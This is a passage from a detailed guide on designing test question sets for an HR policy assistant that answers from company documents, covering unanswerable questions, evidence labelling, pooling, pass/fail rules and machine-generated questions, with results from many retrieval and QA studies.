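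Questions with a missing detail are still a serious weakness. The test by Sharma and colleagues is the most relevant to the HR team because one of its collections consists of fictional company policies. In a single run through the questions, Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models, recognised 11 of the 13 questions with missing evidence and all nine with false premises, but only four of the 12 underspecified questions and nine of the 13 ambiguous ones.

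Those numbers are small, and another result complicates them. The same system recognised only 13 of 38 questions that people had written and marked as having no answer in the documents. The human questions may be subtler, or some of their labels may be wrong, but in either case the problem of missing evidence isn't solved.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same order of difficulty. It tested ten models with search tools, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 unanswerable multi-step questions. The best model gave a suitable refusal or correction only 42.9% of the time. All ten did best on false premises (17% to 59%) and worst on underspecified questions (1% to 12%). A search can find a document that contradicts a false premise, but not one that shows the employee forgot to mention a country.

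A real product should do better, because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes and never told them they could decline. But instructions may not be enough. Rosenthal and colleagues told their models to say when they needed clarification, and most still picked a plausible meaning and answered.

Employees will rarely be able to tell that this has happened. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions with missing context, and 52% were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that a model can notice that information is missing while reasoning and still give a definite answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), research agents usually made an assumption even when they recognised that the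 request was incomplete.

The HR team should therefore write more underspecified questions than its tickets suggest, and make the missing-evidence questions hard by asking about things that a policy almost covers. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models on pages that either left out the answer or gave only a broader category. Compared with no page, a page that left out the answer raised the rate at which models declined to answer by 28.5 percentage points, but a page that gave the broader category raised it by only 14.7. The sick-dog question is easy by this standard. A harder one would ask whether bereavement leave covers a step-grandmother when the policy grants it only for "close family".

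### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A diagnostic set is one that the team fills with hard cases. It covers many situations and exposes failures, but its score does not show how often the system fails in use. To estimate that rate, the team needs a representative sample, drawn with known probabilities from the questions employees ask.

The two can give very different numbers for the same assistant. In the earlier example, users ask 100,000 questions a month, of which 90,000 are routine and 10,000 are awkward. Here we divide the awkward ones by type. The diagnostic set has 50 questions of each kind, and for simplicity we assume the assistant fails on them as often as on real questions of that kind.

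| Kind of question | Asked per month | Failure rate | Bad answers per month | In diagnostic set | Expected bad answers in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Several passages or a chain | 7,000 | 1.5% | 105 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Conflicting or outdated documents | 2,000 | 6.5% | 130 | 50 | 3.25 |
| Unanswerable | 1,000 | 31.5% | 315 | 50 | 15.75 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

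The assistant fails 10% of the diagnostic set and 1% of questions in real use, and both figures are correct. The diagnostic set is much better for finding out what to fix. It shows that unanswerable questions cause almost a third of the bad answers, even though they make up only 1% of the traffic. A random sample of 200 real questions would contain about two unanswerable ones.

If the team knows each kind of question's share of the traffic, it can weight the failure rates in the table by those shares and add them up, which gives 1% again. But this works only if the questions within each kind are typical, and experts looking for failures don't write typical questions. The estimate is also unstable with only 50 routine questions. If the other three kinds fail at exactly the rates shown, it is 0.55% when no routine question fails and 2.35% when one does.

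A team can also misread a diagnostic score as a target. The hamel.dev guide warns that if a system passes every test, the tests probably aren't hard enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. That advice makes sense for a diagnostic set, but a 70% pass rate would be alarming in live service. Once the assistant reliably passes a question, the team can move it to a regression set and rerun that set to check that old problems haven't returned. Anthropic's engineers expect a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression sets.

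Before launch, the HR team has no real questions to the assistant to sample. The nearest substitute is a random sample of helpdesk tickets. It should cover a full year, because a single month might miss the rush of questions about carrying over holiday. Employees may ask the assistant different things than they ask the helpdesk, especially about subjects that embarrass them, so the team should replace the tickets with a random sample of pilot questions as soon as it can. It should keep the sample in a separate file that the engineers don't use to improve the assistant.

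### A question set fixed in advance

Even a carefully built set can give misleading results if the team keeps changing it after seeing how the system did. Dropping questions the system failed, as the education start-up in the O'Reilly article did, makes the system look better, and adding only questions it fails makes it look worse.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested RAG products for lawyers, some of which vendors had advertised as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions on 22 March 2024, after trying only one of them on any product. They ran the questions over the next two months, slightly rephrased a few that had not drawn a factual answer, and marked the ones they had changed.

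The set had 80 general research questions, including some from bar-exam preparation, and 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave no sources for its key claims.

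LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of about 17%, but 62% of its answers were incomplete, and nearly half of the rest were hallucinated. These results are for products from spring 2024 and are weak evidence about today's versions.

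Overall, accuracy was highest on questions with false premises, which fits the more recent findings. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw product often corrected the premise, whereas Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of these questions. The grading of these questions was generous, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources also counted as correct.

The questions were fixed in advance, but they were not representative. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, and say in their discussion of limitations that they were not estimating the hallucination rate across all legal queries. Only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask. Yet Magesh and colleagues write in the abstract that the tools hallucinate between 17% and 33% "of the time", and Sharma and colleagues repeat the range as a share of queries without the qualification. The study is strong evidence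 against the claim that RAG had eliminated hallucinations, because testing that claim required only a fair set of hard questions, but a law firm can't use it to estimate how many of its own queries will go wrong.

The HR team can adopt the useful part with little effort by saving a dated copy of its questions before the assistant answers any of them. It can still add questions later, as long as it records when and why, and reports results on the original set separately.

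### How many questions

Recommended sizes vary mainly because they are for different jobs.

| Purpose | Suggested size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Guide early development | 20 to 50 tasks | Anthropic |
| Discover types of failure | About 100 varied runs, with a person reading at least 30 before getting help from an AI agent | hamel.dev |
| Check a rule with code | A few passes and a few failures for each condition | hamel.dev |
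| Build and check an LLM judge | 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure | hamel.dev |
| Rerun after every change | Often grows to 100 or more | hamel.dev |

These figures are rules of thumb from experience. For discovering failures, the hamel.dev guide also recommends continuing past 100 while new runs still reveal new problems. For the set the team reruns after every change, coverage matters more than the number of questions. The HR team's 58 questions would be enough to start with, and the set should grow as the pilot reveals new kinds of failure.

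None of these sizes is meant for measuring a rare failure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are bad, the HR team would need a representative sample of about 300 questions, even if the assistant answered every one well.

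## Recording the evidence and the rule for passing

For each of its 58 questions, the HR team has to record what a correct answer must contain and which passages support it. The engineers have not yet chosen a retriever or a way to split the documents, so the records can't depend on either.

### Labelling chunks, documents or spans

The passages that support the correct answer are the question's gold evidence. A retriever returns chunks, but a chunk number identifies the evidence only while the files are cut the same way. Suppose the rule about falling ill on holiday occupies characters 2,100 to 2,500 of the UK absence policy, a 6,000-character file. If an early prototype cuts files every 1,000 characters, the rule is in chunk 3, and the policy lead might record it as "UK absence policy, chunk 3".

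A month later the engineers switch to chunks of 600 characters. Chunk 3 now covers characters 1,200 to 1,800, which contain the instructions for phoning in sick, and the rule is split between chunks 4 and 5. The scoring program marks a retriever wrong if it returns the rule and right if it returns the phone instructions.

Document labels avoid this problem. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, scored retrieval by document on 532 questions about Canadian case law, which let them compare chunk sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 characters. But document labels are coarse, so retrieving any of the ten chunks of the UK absence policy would count as a success, including the phone instructions.

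A span label gives the file and the character positions where the evidence starts and ends. In *LegalBench-RAG*, Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024) labeled almost 7,000 questions on 714 contracts and privacy policies this way, and stored the quoted text with each span. They took clauses that legal experts had annotated for four older datasets and traced them back to their positions in the original files. This saved money, since they estimate that replicating one of the four datasets would cost about $2 million. They also dropped whole categories of questions where the annotators had been inconsistent about how much text to mark.

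Their questions are easier than an employee's in one respect, because each describes the document it is about. Every answer also comes from a single document. The newer sets by Sharma and colleagues include questions that need several passages, and a program rejects any quotation it can't find word for word in the source.

Span labels suit the HR team best, and they take little extra work, since the policy lead only has to highlight the text. The team needs to keep a fixed plain-text copy of every policy, because converting a PDF with different software can shift the character positions. Storing the quotation as well lets a program find the passage again.

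### Scoring the retrieved text

With spans, a program can compare the retrieved text with the gold evidence character by character. Recall is the share of the gold evidence that the retriever returned. Precision is the share of the returned text that is gold evidence. Suppose the retriever returns five 600-character chunks, including chunk 4 but not chunk 5. Chunk 4 holds the first 300 of the rule's 400 characters, so recall is 75%. Precision is 300 out of 3,000, or 10%.

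Even at a recall of 75%, the missing 100 characters could be the sentence requiring a doctor's note. The team should therefore also count how often the retriever returns all of the evidence needed to answer a question.

Low precision is less alarming, because short spans make it almost inevitable. On questions about apps' privacy policies, one of Pipitone and Houir Alami's set-ups had 14% precision and 9% recall when it returned one chunk, and 3% precision and 84% recall when it returned 64. They also used their spans to compare two ways of cutting the documents, which chunk labels would not have allowed. The result is hard to trust, though, because the paper prints almost identical figures for two different set-ups.

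Engineers use retrieval scores to find out why an answer failed, not to decide whether it passes. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) pairs each question with a long answer and a supporting passage to separate retrieval failures from hallucinations and reasoning failures.

### Valid passages that nobody marked

The policy lead marks the rule in the UK absence policy, but may not know that the UK holiday policy repeats it. A retriever that finds only the holiday policy then scores zero, even though it found the rule. The error is worse if the team concludes that the assistant should have declined because no gold evidence was retrieved, since they would then record a correct answer as a bad one.

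Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how often this kind of reasoning goes wrong. They ran four search methods on 858 questions from a benchmark of conversations and had language models judge whether the top five documents contained the answer. When the weakest method retrieved no gold document, the language models still found the answer in its results 28% of the time, compared with 72% for the strongest method, so the labels were least reliable for the best retriever. For a question about why glucose meters don't pick up other sugars, the retriever found a document that the benchmark listed as irrelevant, even though it contained the same explanation, word for word, as the gold document.

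Kochergin and Konovalov tested whether their judging models were too generous. When they swapped in documents from other conversations, their main judge accepted only 4% of them as sufficient. They also gave the disputed documents from three of the search methods to a small language model, which answered 62 to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% when it had no documents. The problem was milder on a second benchmark labeled by human annotators. There, excluding borderline cases, the share of apparent misses that really lacked the answer fell from 72% to 50% as retrieval improved. On the first benchmark, it fell from 68% to 10%.

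Missing labels may do less harm to comparisons between systems. Zhao and colleagues asked legal annotators to judge what their four best set-ups had retrieved for 30 questions, then added the relevant documents to the gold evidence. Scores for placing relevant documents near the top rose substantially, but on each measure only one pair of set-ups, which had been almost tied, changed places.

The HR team also can't accept every near-copy as valid, because the German absence policy may share most of its wording with the British one and still be wrong for someone in Leeds.

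### Pooling

Researchers who build test collections for search engines have a standard remedy, called pooling. They run several search systems on each question, combine the top results into a pool and have people judge every document in it. They then treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes a famous 1999 example from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute, NIST. For each of 50 topics, assessors judged the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of search results. This came to about 1,700 documents per topic, out of 525,000.

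Pooling can be unfair to a system that took no part in it, because nobody has judged the documents that only that system finds. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, studied a pool drawn from about a million news articles. Its relevant documents tended to contain the words of the topic's title, because most systems rank such documents first. One system built its queries from documents already known to be relevant in an older collection, and it found about 405 relevant articles that no other system found. If it had been left out of the pool, its score would have been 23% lower. That was the largest drop, and all but one of the other systems would have lost 8% or less.

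The 1999 collection has held up much better. Voorhees and colleagues ran modern neural search models on it and had assessors judge 3,842 previously unjudged documents. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of the systems barely changed. The collection's pool was deep and varied, and included results from searches that people had refined by hand. A pool that is too small for its collection can go out of date quickly. According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), NIST already discourages using a 2021 collection for this reason.

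An HR team with a few thousand pages of policy can therefore pool search results before its own assistant exists. Sun and colleagues combined a keyword search, an embedding-based search and an AI agent that explored the files with command-line tools. An engineer can set up all three to search the HR policies by paragraph. If the team takes the top five paragraphs from each method for every question, and overlap reduces the 15 to about ten, an HR adviser will have about 580 paragraphs to judge for the 58 questions. At 20 seconds each, this will take a little over three hours.

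Sun and colleagues classified pooled documents as required, valid but unnecessary, or invalid. The HR team needs a similar distinction. The holiday policy can replace the absence policy if it gives the rule and both conditions, but without the doctor's note it is relevant and not enough. For questions that draw on several passages, the team should also record whether the assistant needs all of them or any one.

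When the finished assistant retrieves an unmarked passage that looks useful, somebody judges it and adds the verdict to the record. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, used this method at JPMorganChase, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In tests on four public datasets, leaving one family of search systems at a time out of the pool put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Judging the newly retrieved documents corrected all 19. GPT-4.1's own judgements defined the correct order, so the test shows that the method removes the pool's bias but doesn't show that the judgements were right.

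### Required facts and forbidden statements

A reference answer is an example of a correct answer that an expert has written or checked. It shows a grader what the team wants, but scoring answers by how closely they match it works poorly, because a correct answer can use different words or, as with the impact-assessment chatbot, be much longer.

A list of required facts is easier to apply. TREC's organisers call these facts "nuggets" and have used them since 2003. Each must be small enough for a grader to say whether an answer contains it. In TREC's 2024 track for RAG systems, assessors marked each fact as "vital" if a good answer had to include it and "okay" otherwise (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *The Great Nugget Recall*). The main score is the share of vital facts that an answer states in full. For the sick-on-holiday question, the vital facts are the rule and its two conditions,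 so an answer that leaves out the doctor's note scores two out of three.

An assessor took about two and a half hours to write the facts for one TREC topic, or one hour to edit a language model's draft. Those topics were broad, such as how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, and had about 14 facts each, whereas most HR questions need only three or four.

Old helpdesk replies are a good source of facts for each question. *FreshStack* (2025) used a similar source, with GPT-4o extracting the facts from questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. But *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that a capable RAG system can reproduce facts that another language model came up with, so if a model drafts the facts, a high score may partly reflect how similar the two models are. Each question needs so few facts that the policy lead can write them without a machine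 draft.

The TREC score doesn't penalize invented claims, which matters a great deal to the HR team. An answer with all three vital facts and an invented limit of ten days would get full marks. TREC checks separately whether the cited passages support the answer. In the 2025 track, graders compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and recorded full, partial or no support, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). A sentence without a citation counted as unsupported.

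The HR team can also list forbidden statements, which are specific mistakes the experts expect. Sun and colleagues write these for questions where a similar document could mislead the system, and call them "anti-hallucination facts". For the sick-on-holiday question, one might be "The doctor's note is due within three days", if that is the German rule. The team can't list every invented claim, so it still needs a general rule against unsupported claims.

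### The pass/fail rule

The team can now write its rule for passing. An answer to an answerable question passes if it states every vital fact, contains no forbidden statement and makes no claim about company policy that the documents don't support. To pass on an unanswerable question, the assistant has to do what the record specifies, such as asking which country the employee works in.

Anthropic's engineers say that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test. The HR rule may not meet that standard at first. If an answer asks for "medical evidence", one adviser may accept this as meaning a doctor's note and the other may not. They have to settle the point and write down their decision.

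The policy lead and the two advisers can check the rule before the assistant exists, by using edited reference answers. The policy lead deletes a condition from one answer, puts the German deadline into another and rewords a third without changing its meaning. The advisers then grade the edited answers separately. A fair check needs plenty of bad answers, and editing supplies them. If only one answer in a hundred were bad, an adviser who passed everything unread would still agree with a careful colleague 99% of the time.

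Anthropic's engineers also recommend checking that the reference answer passes. If it doesn't, the rule is faulty. If a strong model later fails a question in all of many attempts, they advise suspecting a fault in the question before concluding that the model can't answer it.

The HR team could sort bad answers by how much harm they might do. A bad answer would be severe if it exposed someone's private information, or if an employee who relied on it might lose pay, time off or a legal right. The rest would be moderate.

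| Type of bad answer | Severe example | Moderate example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | Says that employees can reclaim at most ten days | Says that HR replies to holiday queries within two days |
| Wrong country or outdated rule | Gives a UK employee the German deadline for a doctor's note | Names last year's form, which links to the new one |
| Missing vital fact | Leaves out the doctor's note | Leaves out where to send the form |
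| Guess at an unclear question | Gives the UK holiday allowance to someone in Germany | Describes the commuting allowance to someone planning a business trip |
| Disclosure | Says why a colleague is on sick leave | None, since every disclosure is severe |

The team should count unnecessary refusals separately from invented policies. An employee sent to the helpdesk loses some time but doesn't get false information. With a combined rate, the team also couldn't see that a change had reduced invented policies by making the assistant refuse more often.

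To measure a failure rate, the team has to count bad answers, so every answer must either pass or fail. Ratings from 1 to 5 leave open which answers count as bad, and their average can hide the worst ones. Suppose one version of the assistant gets 95 fives and five ones, and another gets 80 fives and 20 fours. Both average 4.8, but the first has given five terrible answers and the second may have given none. The hamel.dev guide recommends pass/fail verdicts over rating scales. The team can still record how many vital facts each answer contained, to help the engineers see whether a failing answer was nearly right.

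Severe bad answers should also be counted separately. If 200 of the 1,000 bad answers a month are severe, the severe rate is 0.2%, and measuring it takes a much larger test than measuring the overall 1% rate. Each extra severity class makes the counts smaller, so two classes are probably enough.

### A complete record

Here is the full entry for the sick-on-holiday question, with invented details.

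| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | HR-017, version 1, written 7 September 2026 |
| Question | "I'm in the UK office and fell ill on holiday. Do I get the days back?" |
| Origin | Helpdesk ticket, with the name removed |
| User group and type | UK permanent staff; single lookup; answerable |
| Gold evidence | UK absence policy, 2026 edition, characters 2,100 to 2,500, with the full quotation |
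| Alternative evidence | UK holiday policy, 2026 edition, characters 5,310 to 5,655, with the full quotation; either passage is enough |
| Vital facts | The employee can reclaim the days; must report the illness on its first day; must send a doctor's note |
| Okay facts | Where to find the form |
| Forbidden statements | The note is due within three days (German policy); the employee can't reclaim the days |
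| Reference answer | "Yes, you can reclaim the days you were ill, as long as you reported the illness on its first day and send a doctor's note." |
| Severity | Severe if a vital fact is missing or a forbidden statement appears; otherwise the grader decides |
| Agreement | Two HR advisers gave the same verdicts on eight edited answers |
| In force | From 1 January 2026 |

The record doesn't mention a chunk, an embedding model or a prompt, so the team can use it to test any assistant that answers from these policies.

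### When a policy changes

Suppose that from 1 January 2027 the company requires a doctor's note only when an illness lasts more than seven days. The policy lead gives version 1 of the record an end date of 31 December 2026 and writes a version 2 with the new passage and facts. The lead also adds the old rule, that every illness needs a note, to the forbidden statements, because an assistant that retrieves the 2026 edition will repeat it. The team keeps version 1 because an answer given in December 2026 was right if it followed the policy in force at the time.

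A program can find many of the affected records by searching the new edition for each stored quotation. It updates the character positions if the quotation has moved and alerts the policy lead if it has disappeared. This search misses a new document that overrides an unchanged passage, such as a memo suspending the rule for warehouse staff. So whenever HR issues a policy, somebody has to reread the records on that subject and repeat the pooled searches for them.

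If the team discovers that the holiday policy had contained the rule all along, it corrects the mistake in its record and rescores its earlier results. It leaves earlier results alone when the policy itself changes.

Constantly correcting the labels would make scores from different months impossible to compare. Sun and colleagues, who describe their gold labels as "revisable hypotheses", score every system against the labels in the original release and save corrections for the next one. The HR team can do the same by numbering each release of its evaluation set and storing that number and a copy of the corpus with every score. To compare January's assistant with December's, the team runs both on the January release with the January policies.

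## Generating questions by machine and checking them against real ones

The HR team's 58 questions take the policy lead more than 14 hours, at 15 minutes a record. A language model can draft the 60 extra questions planned for week 3 in a few minutes, so generated questions can soon outnumber the ones employees have asked. Generated questions also differ from real ones in ways that change a test's results.

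### One passage, one question

The simplest method is to pick a passage and ask a language model to write a question that the passage answers. Hong and colleagues used this method as a baseline. Their prompt contained one document and little more than the instruction "Please generate a query relevant to the information provided above." Nobody has to label the gold evidence, since it is the passage the question came from.

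A model given the sick-on-holiday rule might write, "Under what conditions may UK employees reclaim annual leave if illness occurs during a period of holiday?" Like the questions the policy lead might write straight from the policies, this one borrows their wording and is certain to have an answer. It is also over-specific, because it names the country and presupposes that there are conditions. One passage is enough to answer it, because the model wrote it from only one.

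Users' questions are less neatly written than generated ones. A summary of the Hong project on jxnl.co (2025) contrasts the generated question "What is the purpose of artifact versioning in Weights & Biases?" with "artifact versioning not working", which a user would be more likely to type.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared machine-generated questions with students' own for a chatbot at a university faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and a survey collected 322 questions that students had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8, with one student asking only "Timetable?" The generated questions drew on 165 sources fairly evenly, whereas a quarter of the student questions that had a source needed the academic calendar. For 49% of the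 students' questions, no single page held the answer, often because it depended on live data or the student's own circumstances. The students may have written shorter questions in a survey than they would to a chatbot, but that would not explain why so many of their questions couldn't be answered from a single page.

Hong and colleagues improved the prompt by adding a description of the product and some real questions to imitate, which brought retrieval scores on the generated questions closer to those on real ones. The HR team could use helpdesk tickets as the examples, after someone removes the personal details. Software can do only part of that job. In *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025) had GPT-4.1 mask sensitive details before another model wrote questions. GPT-4.1 handled most kinds of detail correctly 75 to 90% of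 the time, including 88% for salaries, so a person would still have to catch about 12 salaries in every 100.

### Choosing the attributes first

In the hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar warn that simply asking a language model for test questions produces generic, repetitive ones. For products without users, they recommend first choosing a few dimensions along which questions vary, preferably ones where the team expects failures. The team writes 20 combinations of attributes from these dimensions by hand. A model then generates more combinations with one prompt and turns them all into questions with another, because separating the two steps avoids repetitive phrasing.

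For the HR assistant, the dimensions could be who is asking, what they want, and what makes the question awkward.

| Who | Wants to | Complication | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK shift worker | Check whether a case meets a rule | Leaves out a detail | "was ill on my day off do i get it back" |
| Employee moving from Munich to Leeds | Work out timing | Two policies seem to apply | "still signed off when I move, when does UK sick pay start?" |
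| Manager | Follow a procedure | The policy changed recently | "how do I approve parental leave now" |
| German permanent employee | Look up a fact | No policy covers it | "Is there paid leave for my sister's graduation?" |

Five user groups, eight intents and four complications make 160 combinations. The team can list them all, discard the impossible ones and pick 60, which guarantees that unusual cases are considered. It can also ask the model for combinations directly. Husain and Shankar find the model's combinations more realistic but more generic, with fewer rare cases. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) describes a tool based on a similar idea. An administrator defines categories of users and questions before generation starts. For an embassy's chatbot, the user categories might be diplomats, students, workers and tourists.

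The policy lead still has to find the passage that answers each question written this way, or confirm that there isn't one. The method also covers only the dimensions the team thought of.

### How CoverSynth builds a question

CoverSynth, the generator that Sharma and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI, starts from the documents but controls the attributes too.

It begins by splitting the documents into passages. A model infers a few personas (descriptions of likely users) and a "lens", an instruction for reading the passages. For HR policies, the lens might be "which entitlement does this passage set, and for whom?" GPT-5.4 then lists the concepts in each passage, and a program joins them into a graph, linking each concept to as many as 15 others with similar meanings and adding links where one passage refers to another. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities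 of closely linked concepts. One community in the HR corpus might contain sick pay, pay bands and doctors' notes, although these come from three documents.

Within each community, a planner searches for sets of passages that could support a question. One passage may hold a fact by itself, two to four may be needed together, or passages may contain competing claims. The kind of set determines which question structures are possible: a single lookup, several independent lookups, or a chain. GPT-5.6 Sol receives a structure, a persona and an intent, and drafts a question with supporting quotations.

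The draft then has to pass several checks:

- A program looks for an exact match for each quotation in its source and records the character positions.
- A model playing the persona decides whether it would really ask this at work. It objects to phrases such as "according to the document" and to questions that list the parts of their own answer.
- If the question shares too many words with the passage, or copies a distinctive phrase, the generator tries to reword it.
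- An adversarial verifier, a model with instructions to look for faults, checks whether the quotations are enough to answer the question and whether the question gives the answer away. For a chain, it also checks that the question doesn't reveal the link between passages.

The wording check only prompts a repair. A draft that still fails any of the others after two repairs is dropped.

To make an unanswerable question, CoverSynth applies one controlled edit to a question that has passed, like deleting "I'm in the UK office" from the sick-on-holiday question. One model checks that the edit caused the intended problem, and another tries to answer the edited question from the corpus. CoverSynth keeps the question only if that attempt fails. Because only one detail changed, the team knows why the assistant should decline.

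These steps deal with copied wording, excess detail and reliance on one passage. But all the checks except the quotation search and the word count depend on language models' judgment, including the check on whether an employee would ask the question.

### Measuring coverage and evidence

Two of CoverSynth's coverage measures score how evenly questions are spread over a set of categories. If p is the share of questions in a category and n is the number of categories, the score is the sum of −p log p over all categories, divided by log n. It is 1 when every category has the same number of questions and 0 when one category has them all. Persona coverage uses the personas as categories, and attribute diversity uses the 32 combinations of eight intents, one or several files, and one or several steps.

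On the HR team's grid of user groups and question types, the 40 collected questions score 0.73. Adding two questions to each of the nine empty cells raises the score to 0.90.

Two other measures concern the documents: the share of topic clusters without a question, and the share of documents in at least one cluster with five or more questions. CoverSynth scored better than the existing question sets on nearly every comparison. Its attribute diversity was 0.77 to 0.91 across five document collections, versus 0.35 to 0.70 for the existing sets. The main exception was a collection of legal files, where 76% of documents were in a cluster with five or more questions, compared with 99% for the existing set.

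Even coverage is useful in a diagnostic set, but real use is uneven. The HR team's diagnostic set, with 50 questions of each of four kinds, scores the maximum of 1 for evenness across those kinds. A perfectly representative sample of the assistant's traffic, 90% of which is routine, would score 0.29. A high score therefore can't be evidence that a set resembles real use.

Sharma and colleagues also test the gold evidence with a reader, a model that answers from the passages it receives. Sufficiency is the share of questions that the reader answers correctly from the gold evidence alone. Uniqueness is the share of those questions that the reader gets wrong when it receives three similar-looking passages instead. The sick-on-holiday question would fail the uniqueness test if the team had marked only the absence policy, because the holiday policy repeats the rule. Necessity is the share of gold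 passages whose removal makes the reader's answer wrong.

On the fictional company policies in the RepLiQA collection, the generated questions scored 0.91 for sufficiency, 0.90 for uniqueness and 0.49 for necessity, so the reader didn't need about half of the marked passages. Some were probably redundant, but a passage can also help a system find the answer even if a reader who already has the answer doesn't need it. Across the five collections, sufficiency ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, even though the verifier had accepted all of the evidence. Questions written by people have the same problem. On a set about IBM products, they scored 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the generated ones. The HR policy lead should read the evidence for each generated question before using that question.

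### Harder questions and real questions

Sharma and colleagues tested three search methods and six AI agents on RepLiQA, running each agent three times. For 118 of the 130 human questions (91%), every system cited every gold document in every run. This happened for only 12 of the 100 generated questions. (The abstract gives the number of systems as 12, but the detailed results are for nine.)

Much of the difference must come from the structure of the questions. Each human question had a single gold passage, whereas 72 of the generated ones needed several documents, which gives every system more chances to miss one. The gap was smaller on the IBM collection, at 50% of human questions against 23% of generated ones, and half of the generated questions there needed several documents. The best system's average score for finding the right text was slightly higher on the generated IBM questions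 than on the human ones.

The generated questions also separated models better. Sharma and colleagues compared three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, in pairs, using two kinds of agent and two collections, for a total of 12 comparisons. On the generated sets, the larger model scored higher in all 12, with 95% intervals for the difference that excluded zero. On the human sets, the larger model had such a lead in four comparisons, seven were inconclusive, and the smaller model did better in one.

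This helps a team choose between models, since a test that every candidate passes doesn't show which is better. But the researchers acknowledge that producing the expected order doesn't prove the questions are valid. The newer Opus 5.5, which they ran only once, scored no higher than Opus 5 on either generated set.

A harder test that separates models better may still not resemble real use. The HR team could write 100 questions about people who change country, contract and pay band in the same month. These would probably separate strong models from weak ones, but hardly any employee would ask them. Sharma and colleagues did not compare their questions with user traffic. They couldn't have done so on RepLiQA, because its documents describe invented companies and even its human-written questions don't come from those companies' employees.

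### Whether generated questions rank systems correctly

A generated set could still help choose a system if it ranked the candidates in the same order as real questions do. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) uses this to test whether generated questions are a good substitute.

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, applied the test to RAG systems. They used two public datasets based on Wikipedia and two from Pega, a software company. The Pega datasets contained questions people had asked the company's internal assistants. Each dataset had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 using a simple prompt.

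They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the systems two at a time. It takes the number of pairs that both question sets put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. The score ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the first experiment, the language model stayed the same while the retriever returned one chunk, up to five, up to ten, or always ten, however poorly they matched. These settings ranked similarly on the generated and human questions when answers were judged by similarity scores. The average correlation was 0.84 for BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 for two other similarity scores. It was 0.08 for context precision, which measures whether relevant chunks rank near the top. The top chunk was usually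 enough for the generated questions but often not for those in most of the human sets.

The second experiment kept the retriever fixed and compared five language models, or four on one of the Pega datasets. Here the rankings from generated and human questions often disagreed, and some correlations were negative. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, so questions it had written may have favoured it. The human sets may also have been biased, because Pega's experts made their reference answers by editing the assistants' responses. In the retriever experiment, the systems consistently scored higher on generated questions than on human ones.

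The reassuring half of this result is weaker than it looks. Four settings form only six pairs, so one disagreement lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67. Two random rankings would agree at least that well one time in six. Similar results on several datasets make chance an unlikely explanation, but the winning settings were mostly those that retrieved more text, and almost any set of questions might have shown that. Van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they had so few systems.

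Other studies also find that scores are less trustworthy than rankings. Hong and colleagues compared four embedding models on real support questions and on questions generated with their improved prompt. The models ranked in the same order on both sets when measured by how often the right document appeared in the top ten. But the gap between the two weakest models shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 0.2, and on another measure they changed places. The comparison also left out 133 of the 693 real questions the researchers had examined, because no document answered them.

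Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied 51 real queries and 31 generated ones from a TREC collection. Search systems tended to score higher on the generated queries, although the two sets' rankings of the systems agreed moderately to strongly. Systems built on GPT models showed signs of benefiting when GPT-4 had written the queries, but this finding is tentative because there were only 18 such queries. The HR team can avoid the risk by using one company's model to write questions and another's to answer them.

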